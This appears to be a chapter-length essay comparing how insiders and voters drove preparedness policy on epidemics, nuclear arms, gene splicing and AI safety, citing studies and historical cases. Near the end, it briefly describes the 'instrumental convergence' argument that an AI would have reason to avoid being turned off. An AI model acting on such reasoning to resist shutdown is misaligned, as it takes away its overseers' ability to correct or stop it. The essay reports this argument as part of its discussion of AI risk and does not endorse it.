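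Governments have since used the ozone treaty to address climate change. Many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments agreed to amend the treaty to reduce those too. American manufacturers supported the amendment because they were already selling the next generation of coolants. Hardly any voters had heard of it when the Senate approved its ratification in September 2022, by 69 votes to 27. Twenty-one Republican senators voted in favor, a month after every Republican senator had voted against the Inflation Reduction Act.

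## Epidemic preparedness: what informed leaders did without voters

Before 2020, hardly anyone chose how to vote based on epidemic preparedness, so insiders were responsible for almost everything governments had done about it. In the United States, two presidents each took up the subject after reading a book, though both had other reasons too. Both got money for it from Congress without a mass campaign.

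### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

In 1997 a molecular biologist urged Bill Clinton to read *The Cobra Event*, a thriller by Richard Preston about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. The terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, quoted in Time magazine, says the novel led Clinton to meet scientists and cabinet members in April 1998 to discuss bioterrorism. The scientists impressed him so much that he had them brief senior defence and health officials. In May he announced a civilian stockpile of vaccines and medicines, and Congress gave it $51 million for the next year.

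Clinton gave two New York Times reporters a longer list of reasons in the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999). He first cited the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, the Tokyo subway attack and the Oklahoma City bombing, then the remains of the Soviet weapons programmes. He mentioned Preston's novel after these, and said it interested him partly because Preston's sources seemed credible. His account partly fits the timing, since Congress passed a law in 1996, before the novel came out, to train city emergency workers for chemical and biological attacks.

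He also had a motive to play the novel down. Two months earlier, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) had mocked a government about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars partly because of a work of fiction. The book most likely made Clinton pay more attention to a danger he already believed in.

In 2001 officials used the stockpile to send supplies to New York after the attacks of 11 September, and to give antibiotics to people who might have been exposed to the anthrax letters that killed five Americans that autumn. A contract from 2000 for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine also gave the next administration a head start when it decided to buy enough for everyone. But the Clinton administration's public alarm about biological weapons may have helped interest al-Qaeda in them.

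### Bush and the 1918 influenza

In the summer of 2005, George W. Bush read an advance copy of *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic. His homeland security adviser, Fran Townsend, recalls in Good Morning America's *George W. Bush in 2005* that he gave her the book and said, "Look, this happens every 100 years. We need a national strategy." On 1 November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion, including $5 billion for vaccines and drugs (CIDRAP, *Bush asks $7.1 billion to prepare for flu pandemic*, 2005). Barry testified at a Senate hearing the next day (U.S. Senate, *Funding Needs for Pandemic Influenza Preparedness*, 2005). Congress provided about $6.1 billion in two instalments.

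Others were already working on the problem. A timeline by the non-profit Trust for America's Health shows that the health department published a draft pandemic plan a year before Bush read Barry's book. Bird flu was killing people in Asia. A Los Angeles Times editorial (2005) gave most of the credit to the president's summer reading, but also mentioned new research on similarities between the 1918 virus and bird flu. The Senate had voted in late September to add $3.9 billion for flu preparedness, a month before Bush made his request.

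After Hurricane Katrina, voters may have influenced Bush's request without asking for it. By Townsend's account, Bush gave her the book when he returned to Washington from his ranch, apparently just after the hurricane struck. Time reported that he recommended it at a news conference in September, while critics were attacking his response to the storm. He had started reading it before Katrina, so his interest was probably genuine, but by November he also had good reason to fear being unprepared for a second disaster.

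The money paid for vaccine research, antiviral drugs and more manufacturing capacity, including a new kind of flu vaccine factory in North Carolina. In 2006 Congress also created the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) to help companies develop treatments that have no ordinary market.

### Why the supplies ran down

Stockpiled medicines expire, so buying them once isn't enough:

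**yearly cost of keeping a stockpile = value of the supplies ÷ years until they expire**

A billion dollars' worth of medicine that lasts five years costs $200 million a year to replace. Congress may provide the first billion in an emergency bill while it is alarmed, but it then has to find the $200 million every year after the alarm has faded.

The US government often failed to replace supplies in its emergency medical stockpile after they were used or expired. Officials sent out about 85 million protective masks from the stockpile during the mild flu pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. In March 2020 it held roughly 1% of the 3.5 billion masks that the health department thought the country would need in a severe pandemic. When mpox, a relative of smallpox, began spreading in 2022, the stockpile had only about 2,400 usable doses of the newer smallpox vaccine because more than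 20 million had expired.

Staffing, like supplies, was impermanent. Clinton created a White House post for health security, which Bush abolished in 2001 and revived after the anthrax letters. Barack Obama's administration closed the office it inherited, then opened a new one after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Donald Trump's staff merged it into another office in 2018. Because presidents didn't need a new law, they could set up the office quickly and close it easily.

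The New York Times reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine from one company, Emergent BioSolutions, had accounted for nearly half of the stockpile's annual spending for most of the previous decade, and that the company had lobbied hard to keep the contracts. Protection against the threat that had worried Clinton therefore stayed funded while masks ran short.

### Do voters reward prevention?

Politicians might have maintained these supplies if voters had rewarded them for it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that voters reward a president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. They used results from nearly all of America's 3,141 counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each county, they added up disaster damage, federal relief (such as payments for lost crops) and federal preparedness spending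 (such as flood barriers) over the three years before each election. Their equation was roughly:

**vote for the president's party = a × relief + b × preparedness + c × damage + d × its previous vote + county and year effects**

The county effects account for lasting differences between counties, so the results don't simply reflect Florida having more hurricanes than Ohio. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points in that county. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect. Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, not collective help such as clearing debris.

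The government's spending matched the incentives. Between 1985 and 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated what this imbalance cost. An extra 1% of preparedness spending, or $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next four-year term by 0.105%. Average damage per term was $47 billion, so the saving was about $49.4 million:

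**49.4 ÷ 6.7 ≈ $7.37 saved per dollar in one term**

Flood barriers keep working after that, but they wear out, and future savings are worth less than immediate ones. Healy and Malhotra assumed 6% a year for wear and 4% for interest, which brought the total savings to about $15.

Within their margin of error, the savings in a single term could be anywhere from under $2 to about $13 per dollar spent, though even the lowest figure would justify the spending. The $15 figure is also an average, and the next project might save less than the most urgent ones already built. It measures damage to property and crops, not the return on vaccines or masks.

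Later research suggests that voters do want prevention. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, in which 69% would put prevention before relief and 20% preferred relief. The survey also described imaginary governors seeking re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for either prevention or relief. Governors who had spent more on prevention gained 3.3 times as much support as those who had spent more on relief. Gilens, whose earlier work cast doubt on average citizens' influence, blames institutions rather than voters for the neglect of prevention.

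Both results can be true, because the survey told people what each governor had done, while real voters rarely find out. Voters can easily see who sent them a relief cheque, but they don't notice when a flood has been prevented. Gilens and colleagues also found that Americans had approved 82% of state referendums on disaster prevention, compared with 75% of similar referendums in general. With only 11 prevention measures, that difference means little, but the approval rate suggests that voters will pay for prevention when asked directly.

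Voters may undervalue preparedness because they doubt it will work, as well as because they know little about it. Hartmann (2023), in *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, asked people in a flood-prone part of Malawi to choose between imaginary candidates for parliament. Respondents gave candidates more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparations had worked, they valued preparedness about as much as effective relief.

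Officials could therefore earn more credit by publicising what they prevent. In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million for local projects that involved residents and businesses. Between 1996 and 2000 the change in the Democrats' vote share was 1.9 points more favourable to them in counties with these grants than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra warn that other differences between the counties could explain this. The Bush administration cancelled the programme in 2001.

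### What insiders' knowledge was worth in 2020

Specialists had foreseen much of what went wrong with COVID-19. In 2019 the American health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza from China that killed 586,000 Americans. Participants were unsure which agency was in charge and expected shortages of protective equipment. A 2016 British exercise, Cygnus, had already shown officials that their country could not cope with a severe pandemic. Neither exercise came with the money or authority to fix the problems it exposed.

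In October 2019, an international index ranked the United States first and Britain second for epidemic preparedness. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans and over 200,000 Britons. A 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that preparedness scores did not predict infection or death rates, whereas countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections. But a later analysis that adjusted for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have fewer excess deaths.

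Even a well-informed leader could fail to act. On 7 February 2020 President Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward that the new coronavirus spread through the air and was deadlier than flu. In public he kept comparing it to flu, and in March he told Woodward that he liked to play it down, so further briefing would not have solved the problem.

The Covid-19 vaccines were a great success for insiders, whose work most voters had never heard of. Government scientists had spent years studying the related virus that causes MERS and knew how to stabilise the protein a vaccine should target. An American military research agency had funded Moderna's work on mRNA vaccines since 2013. Richard Hatchett, who had worked on pandemic planning in Bush's White House, led an international vaccine fund that supported Moderna within two weeks of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence. The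 first volunteer received a dose on 16 March 2020, and American regulators authorised two vaccines that December.

One widely cited model estimates that COVID-19 vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths worldwide in their first year, an average of about 1.2 million a month. If the earlier research brought the vaccines forward by even one month, it saved very roughly a million lives. Insiders deserve only some of the credit, because Congress didn't provide the billions of dollars needed for trials and factories until the pandemic had caused widespread fear.

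Vaccine development also suited insiders because a few laboratories, companies and agencies could do most of it, whereas testing, masks and distancing needed thousands of hospitals and local officials and the cooperation of almost everyone.

### Everyone had been through it

If direct experience of a catastrophe creates lasting demand for prevention, it should have done so after COVID-19. In September 2021 the Biden administration proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on preparing for the next pandemic, with the largest share for vaccines. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad came once every fifty years, the average loss would be $320 billion a year. Over ten years the plan would cost about $6.5 billion a year, so it would pay for itself by reducing the loss by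 just 2%:

**6.5 ÷ 320 ≈ 0.02**

The Biden administration asked for the first $15 billion for its pandemic plan in the same spending bill as the House's climate programme. House Democrats reduced this to about $10 billion, much of it for ordinary public health work, and the bill then died in the Senate. Its replacement, the Inflation Reduction Act, included no money for the pandemic plan. Biden next asked for about $82 billion over five years, which Congress also did not provide. In December 2022, Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness but provided little new money for the work. The second Trump administration left the office without staff in 2025.

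Public hostility to prevention doesn't explain this, because Gilens and colleagues found that majorities of both Republicans and Trump voters thought the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19. But when they repeated their survey in 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale and support for relief by 3, though most people still put prevention first. The decline fits Downs's account of how attention to a problem fades.

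Living through a disaster may also not persuade people to support preparedness. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research suggesting that people oppose this spending because they lack information, rather than because they lack experience of disasters. People also drew opposite lessons from the pandemic. Some mainly remembered the deaths, while others remembered closed schools, lost businesses and vaccine mandates.

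People in the second group organised, and by September 2021 at least 26 American states had passed laws weakening officials' powers to respond to epidemics. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had led an anti-vaccine group, became health secretary in February 2025. That August his department began cancelling nearly $500 million of BARDA's investments in 22 mRNA vaccine projects, which used the technology that had worked so well in 2020.

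South Korea did better. After a 2015 MERS outbreak killed 38 people there and embarrassed the government, the country changed its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. It was testing widely for COVID-19 while the United States was still struggling with faulty kits. But only five years had passed since MERS, so many officials who had handled that outbreak were still there to apply what they had learned. South Korea's success may owe as much to their experience as to continuing pressure from voters.

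### The Pandemic Agreement

Diplomats had more success than the White House, at least in formal commitments. Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) began negotiating a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. The committee vote was 124 to 0, with 11 abstentions. The agreement commits countries to better surveillance and to sharing vaccines and technology more fairly.

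Few citizens had campaigned for the treaty, but more than 150,000 people in Britain signed a petition demanding a referendum before the government agreed to it. Opponents in several countries claimed that the treaty would let the WHO order lockdowns, and negotiators responded by adding a clause that denies the WHO that power.

The Agreement is still not in force. Countries can't sign it until they have adopted an annex on how to share samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines that companies make from them. They set a target of May 2026 for the annex, and the Agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States took no part in the final negotiations and left the WHO in January 2026.

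### A cause with few organised supporters

A disaster that harms more people does not always create more political pressure. Relatives of the roughly 3,000 people who died on 11 September 2001 lobbied successfully for an independent national commission. After more than a million Americans had died of COVID-19, senators from both parties proposed a similar inquiry, but Congress dropped it from the December 2022 law. Britain held a public inquiry after an organised group of bereaved families campaigned for one. In 2024 the inquiry concluded that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic by concentrating on influenza.

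AIDS activism shows how an organised constituency can change the response to a disease. From 1987 the protest group ACT UP, many of whose members were infected, occupied offices and disrupted meetings, but also studied the science closely enough to argue with researchers. American regulators gave patients earlier access to experimental drugs, and activists won seats on the committees that planned trials. AIDS was already killing the activists and their friends, whereas campaigners for preparedness can't recruit patients of the next pandemic because nobody has the disease yet.

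## Nuclear weapons and genetic engineering: mass protest and scientists' restraint

In the early 1980s, campaigners against nuclear war built one of the largest protest movements in American history, even though the war they feared had not happened and so had no victims to recruit. Others worked more quietly to reduce the same danger. American and Soviet scientists had been meeting privately since the 1950s, and in 1991 a few senators and experts won funding to secure Soviet weapons, although polls showed that Americans opposed sending the Soviet Union direct aid.

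### The Freeze campaign

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. At the time, several peace groups were asking only the United States to stop. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the demand applied to both countries. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the historian Lawrence Wittner describes how carefully the organisers courted ordinary voters, even putting their headquarters in St. Louis instead of on the East Coast.

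On 12 June 1982, protesters marched in New York to demand a nuclear freeze. Wittner puts their number at nearly a million, and the Arms Control Association's *Freeze!* puts it at about 750,000. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on the freeze approved it. Polls in 1983 found that, on average, 72% supported the freeze and 20% opposed it.

President Ronald Reagan, who was expanding the American arsenal, took the campaign seriously. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, told Wittner that it threatened both congressional support for new weapons and Reagan's reelection in 1984. McFarlane led an interagency group, which included the Pentagon and the CIA, that sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but the FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

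In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it also voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected a similar resolution in October. Reagan never negotiated a freeze, and in 1984 he won 49 states against a Democrat who supported one. Most Americans had agreed with the movement's demand, but few based their vote on it. By then journalists had largely lost interest in the movement, and it shrank.

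### Reagan and *The Day After*

The protests had more effect on whether Reagan negotiated than on which weapons he built. In April 1982, a month after two senators announced a freeze resolution, he began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Talks on long-range weapons opened in late June, less than three weeks after the New York rally. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf, who studied American arms control policy of the 1950s through the 1980s, argues that protest can push a reluctant government into talks by increasing the risk that refusing will lose it votes and by strengthening politicians and officials who already want talks.

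Protest in Europe had a similar effect on talks about medium-range missiles. According to Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, West European leaders were pressing Reagan to resume those talks by early 1981. That November, partly to calm protesters, he proposed that both sides give up such missiles entirely. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected the Soviets to refuse, and the Soviets initially did. But the two governments agreed to it in a 1987 treaty and went on to destroy nearly 2,700 missiles.

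The television film *The Day After*, which shows a nuclear attack on Kansas, reached about 100 million Americans on 20 November 1983. Reagan had watched it privately the month before. In his *Diary Entry* (1983), he called it "very effective" and said it left him "greatly depressed", but he concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent. Gizmodo cites a second entry, written shortly before the broadcast, in which he planned to present the film as a reason to continue his policy.

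Craig (2023) argues in *The Day After* that the film of that name and other events in autumn 1983 led Reagan to reverse his rhetoric and policy. The dates only partly support this. Reagan had rejected the idea of a winnable nuclear war eighteen months earlier, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany three days after the broadcast. Two days before the broadcast, the defence secretary and the country's top general had briefed him on the plans for a nuclear war, and he later compared the briefing to the film. He spoke about the Soviets in a more conciliatory way from January 1984, but nobody can tell how much the film, the briefing or the coming election contributed to the change.

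### Did protest or Soviet change cut the arsenals?

The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises Wittner's view that public opinion was the critical factor in governments' decisions to limit or give up nuclear weapons over sixty years. Other historians think the superpowers cut their arsenals because the Soviet Union changed. The protest movement for a nuclear freeze peaked in 1982 and 1983, but the two countries agreed no reductions until after 1985, when Mikhail Gorbachev took power. He faced a failing economy and strongly wanted to spend less on weapons. Some conservatives add that Reagan's hard line forced the Soviets to change, but Abrams's (2001) book review, *Unarmed Forces*, dismisses this claim as mythology.

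Nuclear testing allows a rough comparison between these explanations. In August 1985 Gorbachev halted Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. A halt to testing was one of the freeze campaign's main demands, and the Soviets had gone first, so it should have been easy for Reagan to accept. The Soviets held off for about eighteen months, but the Americans kept testing throughout. If American public opinion was not enough to stop testing even then, it is unlikely to have been the main cause of the much larger cuts that followed.

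Wittner's best reply is that the protesters influenced Gorbachev. Gorbachev's advisers said the Western disarmament movement had affected his thinking, and he told the *Washington Post* in 1988 that he had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar groups. But he was about to host Reagan in Moscow and had good reason to flatter Western campaigners, so Soviet records are better evidence than his interviews.

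### Scientists' private diplomacy

Evangelista (1999), in *Unarmed forces*, used Russian archives and interviews to trace how foreign scientists, doctors and peace activists influenced Soviet policy. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War had met since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, which were closed to the press. In the 1960s American participants argued that missile defences would make the arms race worse. If one country could shoot down half the other's missiles, the other could restore the threat by building twice as many. Soviet leaders at first found it absurd to object to a purely defensive weapon, but in 1972 they signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences.

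Scientists also helped with checking for secret tests. The Soviet government had refused for decades to let foreign inspectors near its test sites. In 1986 the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, who advised Gorbachev, arranged for an American environmental group to install earthquake sensors near the main site. The deal, in which the American government took no part, showed that the Soviets would accept monitoring on their own territory, which sceptics in Washington had doubted.

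Evangelista argues that outsiders struggled to reach the leaders of the centralised Soviet state, but that the state could adopt an idea quickly once its leader accepted it. The scientists' contacts achieved much less under Leonid Brezhnev than under Gorbachev, so they needed a receptive leader. This makes the disagreement about protest and Soviet change less stark, because Gorbachev's rise explains the timing of the cuts, while the scientists help explain why he had workable proposals to choose from.

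### The Nunn–Lugar programme

Senator Sam Nunn told a White House forum in the 1990s that his concern began with a tour of American nuclear bases in Germany two decades earlier. The generals assured him everything was safe. A guard then slipped him a note asking him to visit the barracks, where he heard that some of the people protecting the weapons were on drugs.

The senator later asked General Richard Ellis, the head of Strategic Air Command, whether the United States could tell who had launched a single nuclear missile. Ellis did not know, so he put some of his best staff on the question for about six months. They concluded that the American ability was fair and the Soviet one much worse. This alarmed both men, because Moscow might mistake a missile from a Chinese submarine for an American attack. Ellis commanded the bombers and missiles aimed at the Soviet Union, and he now agreed that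 his own country would be safer if Soviet warning systems were better. An influential senator had persuaded him without any public protest, by asking a precise question that his own staff could answer.

In August 1991 hardliners briefly held Gorbachev captive in a failed coup. Nunn met him days later and got evasive answers about who had controlled the nuclear weapons during the coup. That autumn Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using part of the defence budget to secure Soviet weapons and send emergency aid. Their colleagues objected so strongly to helping the Soviet Union that the two men withdrew the plan. Some senators told Nunn that they could not explain the plan to voters in a one-minute sound bite.

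Nunn tried again with Richard Lugar, a respected Republican. On 21 November they invited senators to breakfast with Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who had just co-written a study of the Soviet arsenal. Within weeks the Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8. It allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million, less than 0.2% of its annual budget. NTI's *The Nunn-Lugar Program* (2012) says that senators who disliked the politics "were won over on the substance", but Nunn helped found NTI, so it is not a neutral source.

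The breakfast worked so quickly because it followed nine years of preparation. From 1982 the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, had paid for American and Soviet experts to meet, and both senators belonged to one of its study groups. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* concludes that foundation-funded research played a significant role in convincing the senators. It expresses less confidence about whether the research also determined the law's contents or only persuaded them that the problem was urgent.

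Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons they had inherited, and the Nunn-Lugar programme employed thousands of weapons scientists who might have sold their skills elsewhere. Ukraine also received security assurances and fuel for its reactors, so the programme doesn't deserve all the credit. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act* called the programme a wasteful and dangerous illusion, and critics worried that American money for scrapping old missiles would free Russian money for new ones. Nunn admits that spending started slowly, partly because the Pentagon had to cut something else to pay for it.

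The freeze campaign faced stronger opposition than Nunn and Lugar did. Freeze supporters asked a president to abandon weapons he had promised to build, and they had to beat him in Congress or in an election. Nunn and Lugar asked for a small sum that no powerful group badly wanted for itself, and the Soviet and later Russian governments mostly welcomed the help. A mass campaign might have hurt Nunn and Lugar, because it would have drawn attention to a form of foreign aid that voters disliked.

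### Biologists pause their own experiments

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to join the DNA of a monkey virus to other genetic material and put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack, alarmed, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and put off the experiment.

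Two years later other researchers found an easy way to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different species. Scientists at a 1973 conference heard about the method and voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study its dangers. Berg then met with six colleagues in April 1974. That July, in an open letter, they asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment: those that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and those that inserted DNA from animal viruses. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the field, to write safety guidelines.

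About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Berg chose the final list of participants himself, and that journalists could attend only if they published nothing until the meeting ended. Donald Fredrickson became director of the NIH later that year, so he was writing about a policy he had helped to run.

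The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive if they escaped. The evening before the final vote, a lawyer warned that the scientists might be liable for any injuries, and others said that the government would insist on having a say. These warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, among them James Watson, who had signed the original call for a pause. An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and the NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

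The scientists' caution also alarmed people who had not attended. Over the next few years members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research, and Fredrickson describes five years of recriminations. None of the bills passed, partly because scientists lobbied against them and partly because new evidence suggested the danger was small.

### The Cambridge hearings

Harvard planned a laboratory for moderately risky work at P3, the third of the NIH's four safety levels, and several of its own biologists objected. Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had long feuded with the university, and Time's *Doomsday* quotes his warning that "a Frankenstein" could crawl out of the laboratory. The city council held its first hearing in June 1976, on the day the NIH released its guidelines. In July it voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments,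 according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, published by an activist group of scientists.

The council also appointed a review board with no working researchers in the field. Its eight members included a nurse, a doctor, a structural engineer, a former city councillor and a former mayor, Daniel Hayes, who ran an oil business. They listened to scientists on both sides for several months.

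In January 1977 they recommended that the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions, mainly that all P3 experiments use weakened bacteria. Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, Harvard biologists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. Meselson's one reservation was that the requirement seemed strict enough for the most dangerous class of experiment. Hayes replied that it added safety "at not much trouble to the researcher".

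The council turned the recommendations into law in February, over Vellucci's objections. The National Library of Medicine notes that the city also required the committees overseeing the work to include laboratory technicians. The NIH rules applied only to scientists with federal money, according to The Press' *One city's concern* (1977). Cambridge closed much of that gap locally in 1981, when it extended its rules to private companies and made them share the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

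Later evidence suggests that the board was too cautious, but so were the experts at Asilomar. Berg (1995) wrote that scientists had done millions of these experiments in twenty years without any documented hazard to public health. It is fairer to judge the board's conclusion by what people knew in 1977. The board rejected both the mayor's alarm and the scientists' claim that federal rules were enough, and its verdict impressed experts who disagreed with one another.

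The ordinance did not drive biotechnology companies away from Cambridge. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, call it the most restrictive in the country and argue that it helped to anchor the industry in the city, because companies knew what the rules were and residents had accepted them. Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway, so the ordinance's own contribution is uncertain. The Cambridge Public Health Department, which helps to run the city's oversight system, praised it in *Municipal Biosafety Oversight* (2023), reporting that recent disputes over laboratories in the city had been about nuisance and housing, while fear still drove the debates in surrounding towns.

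Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as insular, and offers Cambridge as an alternative model. The Cambridge case is good evidence that a small group of ordinary people can judge a technical risk if they have months to study it and hear from experts who disagree. It is much weaker evidence of what millions of people would conclude from news reports. But the board would probably never have existed without the fearful public and the mayor with a grudge who packed the hearings.

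### Why the pause held

A voluntary pause is much easier to keep when few laboratories can do the work. If each laboratory decides independently:

**chance that nobody breaks the pause = (chance that one laboratory keeps it)ⁿ, where n is the number of laboratories**

If each laboratory is 98% likely to comply, the chance that all comply is 67% with 20 laboratories and under 2% with 200. These numbers are invented, but the field was small enough in 1974 that seven people could speak for it and most of its leaders could fit into one conference centre.

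The scientists also gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only two kinds of experiment, so researchers could do other work in the meantime. Public agencies paid for most of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the later guidelines. Scientists earned their reputations by publishing, so anyone who secretly broke the pause would have had to admit it to get the credit, whereas an AI company can keep its methods secret and still sell the results.

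Gene splicing had already attracted some commercial interest. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) notes that company representatives attended Asilomar and that Stanford had applied for a patent on the technique during the pause. But the first major company in the field, Genentech, did not open until 1976. A year later, *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) described patents and briefings for Wall Street. A pause in 1980 would have needed the agreement of investors who stood to lose money by waiting.

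The biologists' shared norms also did little to restrain governments. As Asilomar ended, a Soviet delegate said that the scientific community could stay united in a politically divided world. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet government had already begun a secret programme to make deadlier germs through genetic engineering.

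## What informed insiders have done about AI

### Researchers

AI researchers have never observed a pause like the biologists' in 1974, although many of them think more is at stake. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, but no leading company stopped. Elon Musk signed it in March, the same month he registered his own AI company, xAI.

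In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. The companies risked little by signing, because the statement contained no demands. It has been useful to campaigners, who can cite it to people unable to judge the technical argument. ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers, for example, opens by mentioning the scientists and company heads who have called extinction risk a global priority.

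Surveys suggest that AI researchers' priorities have changed more than their beliefs about risk. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% each time. The share who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of that rise came before ChatGPT and the 2023 statements, so mass publicity can't explain it. However, only about 15 to 21% of those invited took part, and people who cared about safety may have been more likely to reply.

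Many AI experts also don't know the case for extinction risk well. In a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts by Severin Field, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", a central argument in that case. It holds that an AI with almost any aim has reason to avoid being turned off.

Young researchers have responded most visibly. Applications to MATS, which pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Warnings about AI don't account for all of the increase, since the field also became far more fashionable and better paid over the same period. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, so making more students aware of the risk would mostly lead to more rejected applicants unless someone also funds more places and finds more mentors.

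Many safety researchers work inside AI companies, where they can study the most capable models but can't always publish what they find. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, which discouraged people from starting some projects. Officials who rely on published research may therefore know less than the companies' staff.

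### Funders

Much of the money for AI safety comes from very few people. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI, according to Transformer, a publication it funds. For comparison, the computing power to train one frontier model in 2025 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

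Coefficient and a few like-minded donors pay for much of the field's training, including MATS. They also created jobs for people who want to test AI systems or study AI policy without joining a company. Another donor, the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, gave the Future of Life Institute coins worth about $665 million in 2021. In October 2025 the institute organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

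The donors probably influenced government most through policy research. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Researchers there studied, among other things, how to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and several later worked in Joe Biden's White House. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that, according to Politico, helped draft Biden's executive order on AI that year. A few wealthy people who took the risk seriously thus helped shape federal policy within about five years, without a public campaign.

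When so few people decide what to fund, their mistakes spread through the whole field. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of work on mechanistic interpretability misguided. This work tries to find out what happens inside a model, and he blames its surge on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer adds that funders and researchers in this field often share offices, friends and homes, so they have fewer chances to hear disagreement.

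### Companies' promises

The company leaders who signed the extinction statement could act on it without waiting for a law. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Under the policy, the company would pause if a model reached a dangerous level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published a similar policy in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write such policies.

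Anthropic's leaders had feared AI for years, and their beliefs best explain the first safety policy. Outside pressure helped the idea spread when the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023.

Safety staff also won resources inside companies, but could not always keep them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence, but it dissolved the team less than a year later.

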